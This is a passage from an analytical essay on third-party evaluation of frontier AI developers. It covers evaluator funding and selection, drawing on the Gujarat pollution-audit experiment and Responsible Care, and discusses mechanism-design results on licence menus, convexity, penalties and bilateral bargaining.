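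Opponents reply that legislators know less about frontier models than the companies building them, and that the rules legislators write soon go out of date. These are good reasons not to write specific tests into law, but weaker objections to requiring evaluation, since Congress or a state could leave the methods to others, much as the EU Code does.

The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. METR could not promise thorough evaluations to every top developer at short notice, even when the work was voluntary. If a mandate came before there were enough good evaluators, developers would have to delay releases or hire poor ones. The Code avoids this by exempting developers who search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, but this lets some models through without external evaluation. Legislators could also start with the few largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would.

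Compulsory evaluation might also be shallower. A statute seems unlikely to make an unwilling company cooperate as fully as Anthropic has with METR. A developer forced to admit evaluators might route every request through its lawyers and hand over only what the law requires. The Institute for Law & AI would prefer to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when judging a developer's safety.

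It is reasonable to worry that mandatory evaluations may be shallow, but even a grudging evaluation is better than none when a developer would otherwise refuse. The greater risk is that companies such as Anthropic would cut back from deeper voluntary evaluation to the legal minimum once they could cite it as sufficient. A mandate could reduce that risk by reserving extra rewards, such as stronger evidence in court, for developers that give evaluators more than the law requires.

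## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

As with certification, a developer in a voluntary scheme has a say in who evaluates it and sometimes pays for the evaluation. Joining is easier because the developer can pick an evaluator it trusts and drop one it doesn't. But an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to judge its client leniently. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator with an unfavourable report has to ask itself, "Is my business going to dry up?"

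### Why a careful developer might give up the choice

Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and customers pay each developer a price equal to the chance that it is careful. Two evaluators both pass every careful developer, but the strict one also passes 20% of careless developers and the lenient one passes 80%. If customers know which evaluator issued a pass, they pay 0.83 to a developer that passed with the strict one and 0.56 to a developer that passed with the lenient one. A developer that fails with either evaluator gets nothing.

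| Expected price | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Careless developer | 0.17 | 0.44 |

A careful developer does better with a strict evaluator, so it should be happy to let someone else choose, provided they pick a strict one, whereas a careless developer wants to choose for itself. Taking the choice away from developers could therefore attract careful developers and put off careless ones.

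This depends on customers knowing how strict each evaluator is. If customers treat every pass alike, careful developers gain nothing from choosing a strict evaluator, and careless developers will always look for a lenient one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure emissions and reports to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

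The safeguards didn't work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly moved 233 of these to a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

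1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

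Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also took repeat readings at some plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine solids in boiler smoke), but in the repeat readings 59% exceeded it. Auditors seemed to favour numbers just below the limit. Almost three-quarters of their particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

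Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors.

Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

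Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Honest audits changed the plants' behaviour because a regulator acted on them, and most AI evaluators have no regulator to act on their findings.

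The researchers tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy-linked pay began, which suggests that the pay helped.

The experiment didn't test whether plants would join voluntarily, because the audits were compulsory and a plant that didn't file one risked closure. Even so, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, often claiming that the rules didn't cover them, and the new system didn't change that share by a statistically significant amount. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file. Since some plants avoid audits even when the law requires them, avoidance is likely to be more common in a voluntary scheme.

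Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. This system would suit AI better than the experiment's funding arrangement, because developers have far more money than evaluators. A developer could pay for its evaluation without being able to choose the evaluator or negotiate the fee.

### Responsible Care

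At the other extreme, companies in the American chemical industry assessed themselves. The industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the practices, but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

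King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with non-members among about 1,500 companies, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and products.

Companies that were larger, better known or more focused on chemicals were more likely to belong. Members also tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry and to pollute more than similar companies. Given the joining condition, we would expect this of a scheme that requires so little, because a company with a poor record gets some protection from criticism while giving up almost nothing.

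Members then improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that joining showed no sign of making companies clean up faster.

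The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to a large improvement among its members. Without data on non-members, nobody could have seen that the programme might not have contributed to it. AI developers that join an evaluation scheme will probably improve their safeguards too, and some would have done so anyway.

Later accounts support the original findings, but they come mostly from the same researchers. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on three studies of Responsible Care that Lenox wrote with colleagues. It treats the main problems for such schemes as bad companies joining for cover, members shirking and outsiders free riding. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes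 often have third parties check compliance and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

The industry moved partly in this direction. It responded to the findings by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry, whose own institute inspected reactors. Twice the institute gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. An industry-funded evaluator can evidently be tough if it can report members to a regulator.

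### METR's donors

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, with some from Britain's AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in 2024, compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026.

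One argument for this model is that a developer can't threaten to cut a fee it doesn't pay. METR argues in *Why donate?* that a wide range of donors keeps it independent. The model also encourages developers to join, because they get a more credible report for free.

But METR does accept a significant amount of free use of the companies' models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits. More importantly, METR has fixed the payment problem seen in Gujarat but not the problem of choice. Developers still decide whether to let METR in, and donor funding can't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with them.

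A developer might also suspect METR of being biased toward finding serious risks, since people who give money to study catastrophic risks from AI may expect it to find some. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that a particular risk was low, which offers some reassurance. Donations are also an unreliable way to fund inspections of a whole industry. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its donors could lose interest.

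### Faculty's fee

Anthropic pays directly for the embedded work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which tests safeguards and checks whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic cited the "importance and urgency" of the work as its reason and noted that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. CNBC reports that the company would prefer pooled or government money in the long term.

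This is a fair defence of a temporary arrangement. Waiting for a fund to exist would have delayed the evaluation by months, and a large consulting firm can supply staff that a small nonprofit can't. Anthropic also disclosed the payment. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the fee, but a small evaluator with one main client might not be.

However, Anthropic also does other business with Accenture, which could matter more than the fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. Andersen was also large, but it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

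If a firm earns a hypothetical $5 million from an evaluation and $50 million from its other dealings with the developer, a harsh report puts $55 million at risk. Anthropic and Accenture could publish the real amounts. Anthropic could also pay Faculty several years in advance, so that the developer couldn't punish a bad report by stopping the fee. Neither step would address the fact that Anthropic itself chose Faculty.

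### A fund that chooses

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million for each top company, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to reduce the antitrust risk of rivals pooling money. Evaluators would rotate after a set period. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little if the client still chooses the replacement.

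One model for external evaluation is Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. They began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boiler owners had a strong reason to join because an explosion would destroy their property. An AI developer may bear much less of the harm from its models.

The cost of such a fund would hardly deter a frontier developer, which would pay no extra fee for further evaluations once it had contributed. The bigger obstacle is free riding. As Nash notes in a study of trade associations' environmental codes, companies can enjoy many of the collective benefits of membership without joining. Suppose five developers can each contribute $20 million, and each contribution improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $6 million to every developer. If all five pay, each receives $30 million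 in benefits for its $20 million. But a developer that drops out saves $20 million and loses only $6 million in benefits.

The fund could reduce this problem by giving contributors something others can't get, such as the right to say an evaluator they didn't choose has examined them. That would appeal mainly to careful developers. The fund would also need to collect several years of contributions at a time, or its largest contributor could threaten to leave after a bad report.

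### Drawing lots

Random assignment removes the most developer influence, and developers would probably resist it the most. A developer might be assigned an evaluator whose security it distrusts, or one that is also working for a rival. It would also lose the trust that builds up with a familiar evaluator, such as the trust that developed between Anthropic and METR.

One compromise would let developers strike some names from the list before the random draw. Suppose two of six qualified evaluators are lenient. A developer that chooses freely can always get a lenient one, while a random draw gives it a one-in-three chance. Striking two strict evaluators first raises that chance to one in two, and striking all four strict evaluators guarantees a lenient one. The organiser should therefore allow very few strikes and ask for a reason for each, such as a security failing.

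There may also be too few evaluators to assign at random. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can study a frontier developer from the inside. Each evaluator needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive, and longer assignments would suit AI evaluation.

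### Public money

Governments could pay evaluators out of taxes. Developers would pay nothing, and evaluators would not depend on clients or donors for money. This would make joining more attractive unless the government also wanted to see the results. A developer worried about regulators might then prefer to pay for its own evaluation. A grant that left the evaluator in control of its findings would avoid most of this problem.

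Public funding also creates dependence, because an evaluator that relies on one ministry may hesitate to criticise a company the government favours. This funding has been small so far. CAISI's annual budget is about a seventh of what METR raised in six months.

### Paying for problems or for accuracy

An evaluator paid a bonus for each problem it found would look harder for problems, but it might also exaggerate minor faults, which would make honest developers reluctant to let it in. Suppose such a bonus in the forum model raised the probability of catching a cheat from 0.50 to 0.60 but doubled the probability of a mistaken penalty from 0.06 to 0.12. The minimum penalty needed to keep developers honest would fall slightly, from 1.02 to 0.94, while the maximum penalty honest developers would accept would halve, from 4.67 to 2.33.

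The bonus could also undermine itself. If developers became careful, evaluators would find few problems and earn little from the bonus, so they would have less reason to keep looking, and developers could then become less careful again.

Gujarat's accuracy-linked pay avoided much of this, because an auditor could earn the top rate by correctly reporting that a plant was clean. For AI, a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first evaluator's tests, and a central fund could pay the first evaluator according to how closely the results agreed. Honest developers would have less to fear from false alarms, though they would have to give a second team access.

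This works best for results that someone can measure again, such as how many hacking tasks a model completes. It works less well for judgements about a company's practices, because two competent evaluators could interview the same staff and honestly disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, they might both settle for the safest answer.

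## Safety requirements that no set of incentives can enforce

Evaluators with good incentives produce more accurate results, but accurate results aren't enough to enforce some safety requirements. Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that, for certain requirements, any set of fees and rewards that attracts every developer that meets the requirement also attracts some that don't. A requirement that a model pass every test on a checklist can have this problem.

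### A fee and a choice of licences

The proof builds on research into tests whose subjects know more than the tester. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, use the example of a drug company that knows its drug is a placebo. The company may still pay for a trial, because a few useless drugs pass by luck and a pass is worth a lot of money. Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, developed a way to discourage such trials. The company picks a licence from a menu, and the licence's value depends on the trial data.

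Singh and colleagues apply the same bargain to AI:

1. The regulator publishes a menu of licences. Each licence is a rule that turns test evidence into a reward, such as permitted sales, worth between 0 and a cap *R*.
2. A provider pays a fee *C*, chooses a licence and takes the test.
3. The provider enters only if it expects the licence to be worth more than *C*.

A provider's *type* is the probability distribution of the evidence its model produces, for instance how often the model answers correctly. The provider knows its type, but the regulator doesn't. The aim is to design licences so that every compliant provider finds at least one worth more than the fee, while no non-compliant provider does.

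The simplest licence pays *R* for a pass and nothing for a fail. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a provider enters if its chance of passing is above 6% (15 ÷ 250) and stays out otherwise. A test that is too lenient therefore attracts non-compliant providers that could pass by luck, and one that is too strict keeps compliant providers out. In one simulation with a fee of 15% of the cap, compliant providers stayed out once the test was so strict that they passed less than 15% of the time.

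A single pass mark is easy to enforce this way. Suppose a model must score above 0.6 on a test, and the evidence is its answer to one question drawn at random. If a licence pays the developer 25 for a correct answer, it is worth 25 × 0.6 = 15 on average when the model scores 0.6. If the licence fee is 15, only developers whose models score above 0.6 can expect a profit.

### Two failing models that pass together

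Now suppose a model must score above 0.6 on each of two tests, and the evidence is one question drawn at random from either test. Model A scores 0.9 on the first test and 0.4 on the second, and Model B scores 0.4 on the first and 0.9 on the second, so both fail.

A provider that owns both models can toss a coin for each question to choose which one answers. The mixture's average score is 0.65 on each test (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.4), so it passes both.

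The regulator wants a licence that is profitable for the mixture but not for A or B. But half of the mixture's answers come from A and half from B, so for any licence *π*:

expected value to the mixture = ½ × (expected value to A) + ½ × (expected value to B)

If the licence is worth at most 15 to A and at most 15 to B, it is worth at most 15 to the mixture, so the mixture stays out even though it meets the requirement. If the regulator makes the licence worth 16 to the mixture, its values to A and B average 16, so at least one of them expects 16 or more and enters. Adding licences to the menu doesn't help, because the same equation holds for each one.

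### The exact condition

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can achieve the aim exactly when the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. The two-test rule violates this condition, because A and B are in the non-compliant set but their mixture isn't.

A set is *closed* if it includes its boundary, so a model that scores exactly 0.6 must count as failing. The expected value of a licence changes smoothly with the score, so a licence that is unprofitable at every score below 0.6 can't become profitable at 0.6.

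The proof that the condition is necessary is the coin-toss argument, applied to any mixture of any failing models. The proof that it is sufficient goes as follows:

1. Take any compliant provider. Its distribution lies outside the non-compliant set.
2. If that set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from the provider. In terms of payments, there is a rule that pays this provider more on average than it pays any non-compliant one.
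3. Scale and shift the payments so that they stay between 0 and *R*, and so that the highest expected value for any non-compliant provider is exactly *C*. The compliant provider then expects more than *C*.
4. Repeat this for every compliant provider and put all the resulting licences on the menu.

The regulator can put the burden of proof on providers by letting each one propose a licence of this kind. It then only has to check that no non-compliant provider could expect to profit from that licence.

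The theory of forecasting has a similar, older condition. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) credits Kent Osband with observing in 1985 that a scoring rule can reward honest reports of a quantity only if mixing two distributions with the same value of that quantity leaves the value unchanged. Variance fails this condition. A coin that always lands heads has zero variance, as does one that always lands tails, but choosing between them at random is equivalent to flipping a fair coin, which has positive variance.

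### Why checklists cause trouble

Each item on a checklist is enforceable by itself, since a mixture of models that each score 0.6 or less on a test also scores 0.6 or less on it. The problem is requiring a pass on every item, because a mixture of models that fail different items can pass them all. A rule that models must pass at least one test would be a strange safety rule, but it would be enforceable.

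Worst-case rules behave like checklists. If a medical model must be accurate for every group of patients, a model that is poor for children and another that is poor for the elderly may both fail while a mixture of the two passes. Rules about fairness between two groups can have the same problem. If one model heavily favours men and another favours women just as heavily, choosing between them by coin toss favours neither on average.

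It is debatable whether the mixture should pass. If it refuses 65% of dangerous requests about pathogens and 65% of those about cyberattacks, it has met a 60% standard on both. A regulator that dislikes this result probably set the standard too low. But the regulator can't use the test results to enforce a ban on mixtures, because a single model that scores 65% on both tests produces the same results.

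### Three experiments

The first experiment had three possible outcomes and three prohibited probability distributions over them: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A provider chose among the three distributions at random each time, so each outcome came up a third of the time. A naive regulator compared the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately. The mixture matched none of them, so the provider got a licence. When a second regulator also prohibited every mixture of the three, the provider did not participate.

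The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images in which researchers placed birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. Singh and colleagues compared an ordinary model, which often relies on the background, with one trained to do well on the group of images it classifies least accurately. The regulator prohibited the ordinary model and any mixture of it with random guessing, and these prohibited models form a convex set. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250.

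After 300 calibration images, the compliant model's licence grew to the full 250, while the ordinary model's never recovered the fee. The difference came mainly from the hard images, such as waterbirds on land. The result is clear, but the regulator had an easy job because it built its prohibited set from the kind of model it wanted to exclude. A real regulator would rarely have such a good description of the bad models in advance.

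The third experiment used a licence that works like a series of bets. Its value starts at the fee, and each piece of evidence multiplies it by 1 + *λ*(*h* − *τ*), where *h* is the result, *τ* is the pass mark and *λ* is a stake the provider chooses. With a pass mark of 0.6 and a stake of 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the licence by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.7. A licence that starts at 15 ends at about 118 if the model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and at about 0.54 if it gets 60 right. A provider whose model scores 0.6 can't expect to profit, whatever stake it chooses.

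Singh and colleagues applied this to a fairness rule under which a model's rates of positive predictions for two groups had to differ by less than 0.6. Their licence compared pairs of people, one from each group, and measured how often the model's predictions for them differed. This is easy to bet on, but it overstates the gap because two predictions can differ by chance. In their experiment, a model with a true gap of 0.5 gives different predictions 58% of the time, which leaves almost no margin below the limit. A provider with that gap stayed out even though its model met the rule. Providers took part once the gap was down to 0.45.

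### Two workarounds and their victims

A regulator can make the non-compliant set convex by also prohibiting every mixture of failing models. Providers whose models fail the original requirement then can't expect to profit, but neither can some providers whose models meet it.

In the two-test example, a model with a perfect score on one test and 0.6 on the other still fails. Mixtures of such models can average up to 0.8 across the two tests, so the regulator has to exclude every model that averages 0.8 or less. It can do this by charging 15 for a licence that pays 18.75 for a correct answer. But this also excludes models that do fairly well on both tests. A model that scores 0.75 on each comfortably meets the original requirement, but its expected payment is only about 14, less than the fee. If the scores of compliant models were spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 on each test, this workaround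 would exclude half of them.

The problem gets worse as the checklist gets longer. An all-rounder would have to score above 0.9 on each of four tests, or above 0.96 on each of ten, although the official pass mark is still 0.6.

The other workaround is to replace the requirement with a similar one that is enforceable, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups instead of accuracy for the worst group. The harm depends on the substitute. In the fairness experiment, the weighted average excluded compliant providers close to the limit. An average can also let in providers that should fail. If the two-test rule became "average above 0.6", models A and B would both qualify with averages of 0.65. Raising the required average to 0.8 would exclude them, but that would mean using the first workaround as well.

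For a dangerous capability, wrongly excluding a good model is usually a smaller mistake than admitting a dangerous one. It is still a serious problem in a voluntary scheme, because developers whose good all-round models are excluded have no reason to submit them to any testing, and the public learns nothing about those models.

### One question or a thousand

The impossibility depends heavily on what counts as a piece of evidence. In the two-test example, the licence depended on one answer. Real evaluations include many questions, and tossing a coin for each one leaves a recognisable pattern.

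Suppose the regulator asks 1,000 questions from each test and pays 250 to any model that gets at least 625 right on both. A model whose true score is 0.6 on either test has at most about a 6% chance of passing. Its expected payment is at most a little over 14, so it stays out. The mixture of A and B passes about 91% of the time and has an expected payment of about 228. A and B themselves have practically no chance of passing. This licence admits the mixture and keeps out every failing model, which was impossible with one question.

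It isn't perfect, because a compliant model that scores 0.61 on both tests would usually miss the mark and stay out. In principle, though, two questions from each test are enough to fix this. Let the provider announce its two scores, *q*₁ and *q*₂, before the test. For each test, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract the announced score from both answers, and multiply the two results together. If the answers are independent, the product averages (*s* − *q*)², where *s* is the true score. The licence pays:

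*C* + *k* × (*r*² − product for test 1 − product for test 2)

Here *r* is the distance from the lower announced score to the pass mark, and *k* is small enough to keep payments between 0 and *R*. An honest compliant provider expects *C* + *kr*², which is more than the fee. A failing provider is at least *r* away from the announced score on some test, so it can't expect more than *C*. With a fee of 15, however, a compliant provider that scores 0.65 on both tests expects a profit of only about 0.04, so a regulator would want more questions in practice.

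This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem allows every possible distribution of the evidence, whereas here the answers are assumed to be independent. A provider could instead toss one coin before the evaluation and use A or B throughout. The overall results would then be a mixture of A's and B's, and the original argument would apply again. But that provider always supplies a failing model, so excluding it loses little.

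*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) shows that a scoring rule can separate distributions only with flat boundaries if it scores one observation at a time, but can use curved boundaries if it scores several independent observations together. For example, two tosses are enough to measure a coin's variance, because a fair coin gives different results half the time and a coin that always lands on the same side never does. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) reports a similar result for contracts like these. In one broad class of problems, the regulator can reward honest claims about a product's average performance without settling for needlessly weak terms if it has two independent observations, but not if it has only one.

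The first experiment of Singh and colleagues fits this reading. After one observation, the naive regulator's licence would have been worth about 95% of the fee whatever the outcome, so the mixture would have stayed out. The licence became profitable for the mixture only as evidence accumulated. It remained unprofitable for all three prohibited distributions throughout, so the naive regulator enforced its rule as written. If the regulator had meant to ban the mixture too, the weakness was in the rule.

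Checklists are therefore less hopeless than the theorem suggests, if evaluators can ask many questions and get independent answers. They could send the questions in random order from separate accounts, so the developer can't tell which ones belong together. This is harder before a release, when the developer runs the model and knows who is asking.

### What applies to a voluntary scheme

The theorem assumes that the regulator sees only the evidence a model produces. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot came close to meeting this assumption, since the evaluator saw the answers but not the weights. METR's team at Anthropic can see much more. An evaluator with access to internal systems could find out that a developer switches between two models, and judge each one separately. Deeper access can make it possible to enforce a requirement that can't be enforced using test scores alone.

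Singh and colleagues also assume a single provider that knows its own type and maximises its expected profit. Risk aversion alone doesn't make a checklist enforceable. If A, B and the mixture are equally risk-averse, the mixture's expected utility from a licence is still the average of A's and B's. But risk-averse compliant providers may refuse a licence that is profitable on average, so the regulator would have to offer better terms to attract them. A developer that doesn't know how its model will perform can't tell which licence suits it, which is a bigger problem. Ramdas slightly relaxes the assumption that a provider knows its type, by allowing for one that knows its average result but not how much its results vary.

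Other researchers have dropped the assumption of a single provider. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lists studies of risk-averse providers and of several different providers at once, and *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (2026) extends statistical contracts to providers that share limited resources. In *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bornstein, Che and colleagues propose an auction that gives developers a reason to deploy compliant models. Competition could matter a great deal for frontier AI because a certificate is worth less if every rival has one.

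The theorem assumes control over the market, so a provider without a licence earns nothing. Of its assumptions, this one fits a voluntary scheme worst, because a real developer that refuses evaluation can usually keep selling. Suppose a developer earns 200 without a certificate and 250 with one, and a failed test stays private. Passing is then worth only 50. If testing costs 15, a developer that should fail will stay out of the scheme as long as its chance of passing by luck is at most 30%. Such developers are easier to deter than they would be if selling required a licence, but they stay on the market and keep earning 200. If a certificate added less than 15, nobody would join.

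A voluntary evaluator also can't set the rewards. It publishes the results, but customers, recruits and courts decide how much those results are worth. So the positive half of the theorem, which constructs a suitable menu, doesn't apply unless someone else promises rewards that depend on the evidence in the right way. A government could promise such rewards through contracts or legal protection.

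The negative half carries over. If a developer's benefit from joining depends only on black-box results, the benefit to the mixture is still the average of the benefits to A and B. The cost of testing and the outside option take the place of the fee. This assumes that A, B and the mixture would do equally well outside the scheme. If A and B would do better outside it than the mixture, they might stay out while the mixture joined, but the evaluator has little influence over that.

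None of this addresses the honesty condition, because the theorem assumes the test evidence is a true sample of what the provider's model does. It doesn't cover a developer that submits one checkpoint for testing and releases another. Ramdas makes the same assumption and writes that strategic data manipulation is "arguably impossible to handle" within such contracts.

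## When no terms suit both sides

The convexity theorem is about requirements that a regulator can't enforce through rewards. Talks can also break down earlier. Terms strict enough to keep developers honest may drive honest developers away, or both sides may hold out for better terms and miss a deal they would have liked.

### An empty penalty range

Suppose evaluators in the earlier model penalise 40% of cheats and mistakenly penalise 20% of honest developers, while the other values stay the same. The penalty then has to be above 2.25 to deter cheating and below 1.40 to keep honest developers participating, so no penalty can do both.

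| Penalty | Gain from joining honestly | Gain from joining and cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.33 | Joining pays, but cheating pays more |
| 1.6 | −0.04 | 0.09 | Only cheats have a reason to join |
| 2.0 | −0.12 | −0.07 | Nobody joins |
| 2.5 | −0.22 | −0.27 | Honesty beats cheating, but nobody joins |

A penalty of 1.6 is worse than no scheme at all, because membership becomes a sign that a developer is cheating.

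Evaluators could plausibly make this many mistakes when they judge a company's conduct. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI's first set of transcripts left out hundreds of relevant ones, but nothing showed that it was hiding them. An evaluator that treated every gap as concealment would punish disorganised companies along with dishonest ones.

For any penalty to work, evaluators have to get better at telling cheats from honest developers. With these values, they must penalise cheats at least 2.6 times as often as honest developers, but they do so only twice as often. If they wrongly penalised honest developers 10% of the time instead of 20%, any penalty between 1.50 and 2.80 would work. If that rate stayed at 20%, they would have to catch more than 52% of cheats.

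An appeal could help even if it let some cheats escape. Suppose a second team reviews every penalty and upholds 90% of the correct ones but only 40% of the mistaken ones. Evaluators would then penalise 36% of cheats and 8% of honest developers, and any penalty between 1.61 and 3.50 would work.

Raising the value of membership from 0.48 to more than 0.65, or cutting the gain from cheating from 0.35 to less than 0.18, would also reopen the range. A double-blind test that halved this gain would barely reopen the range. The penalty would have to fall between 1.375 and 1.40, and nobody could set a real penalty that precisely.

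### Bargaining when both sides have a secret

An honest developer and a competent evaluator can still fail to agree. Suppose they are negotiating six weeks of access to incident records. Only the developer knows how much it would lose through delay, legal exposure and leaked secrets, and only the evaluator knows how much it values the access. If the evaluator values the access more than the developer would lose by granting it, some payment would leave both better off. But the developer has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and the evaluator has a reason to play down its interest.

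Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining fully solves this problem. They considered a seller with one object and a single buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- Each side does best by reporting its true valuation.
- Each side, knowing its own valuation, expects at least to break even.
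- No outsider puts in money.
- The sale goes ahead whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only then.

More elaborate haggling doesn't help. Once two parties have settled into a way of bluffing, a coordinator could ask for their true valuations, work out how they would have bluffed, and carry out the same outcome. Neither party would gain by lying to the coordinator. A proof about procedures in which the parties tell the truth therefore also applies to procedures in which they bluff.

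Suppose that the developer's cost and the evaluator's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal is worth making half the time. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the average gain across all pairs would be 1/6.

The best result without outside money comes from a simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the evaluator's offer is at least as high as the developer's demand, they deal at the midpoint. Otherwise they walk away. With cost *c* and value *v*, they bluff as follows:

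Developer's demand: ⅔*c* + ¼

Evaluator's offer: ⅔*v* + 1/12

A developer with a cost of 0.3 demands 0.45. An evaluator who values a deal at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they make a deal. An evaluator who values it at 0.5 offers only about 0.42, so the talks fail even though a deal would have created a gain of 0.2.

The two sides agree only when the value exceeds the cost by at least a quarter. This happens for 28% of pairs, although the value exceeds the cost for 50%. The lost deals are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other self-financing procedure does better on average in this example.

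An outsider could make the remaining deals possible with a subsidy that removes each side's reason to lie. The evaluator would pay an amount equal to the developer's cost, and the developer would receive an amount equal to the evaluator's value, so neither could change its own price by lying. If the cost is 0.3 and the value is 0.5, the evaluator pays 0.3, the developer receives 0.5, and the outsider adds the missing 0.2. The subsidy averages 1/6 across all pairs, including those that don't deal, and no fully efficient scheme can have a lower average.

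The subsidy equals the whole possible gain from the deals but recovers only 5/32 of it, the share the parties would otherwise have missed. A funder would rarely find this worthwhile unless the access also benefited people outside the talks, as access to frontier AI should.

A broker who controls the channel between the two sides and keeps the profit blocks even more worthwhile deals. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, where value and cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a broker maximizing profit allows a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.5, which secures half of the possible gain on average. This is a reason to use a nonprofit or public body as the broker.

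### How well the theorem fits AI

The theorem applies only if the ranges of possible costs and values overlap. If the highest possible cost is below the lowest possible value, a fixed price between the two always works. Such a price may exist for narrow tests of a public model, which cost the developer little, but probably not for deep access to internal records.

The impossibility result also requires that valuations can fall anywhere within their ranges. If the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is fully efficient. But even a small chance of valuations in between makes full efficiency impossible, so this exception is unlikely to help in real negotiations.

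Another assumption, according to lecture notes from Ohio State University, is that neither side can prove its valuation. A developer can sometimes prove part of its cost, for instance by showing how many engineers it would need to set up secure access. But it can't easily prove how much a rival would gain from its secrets.

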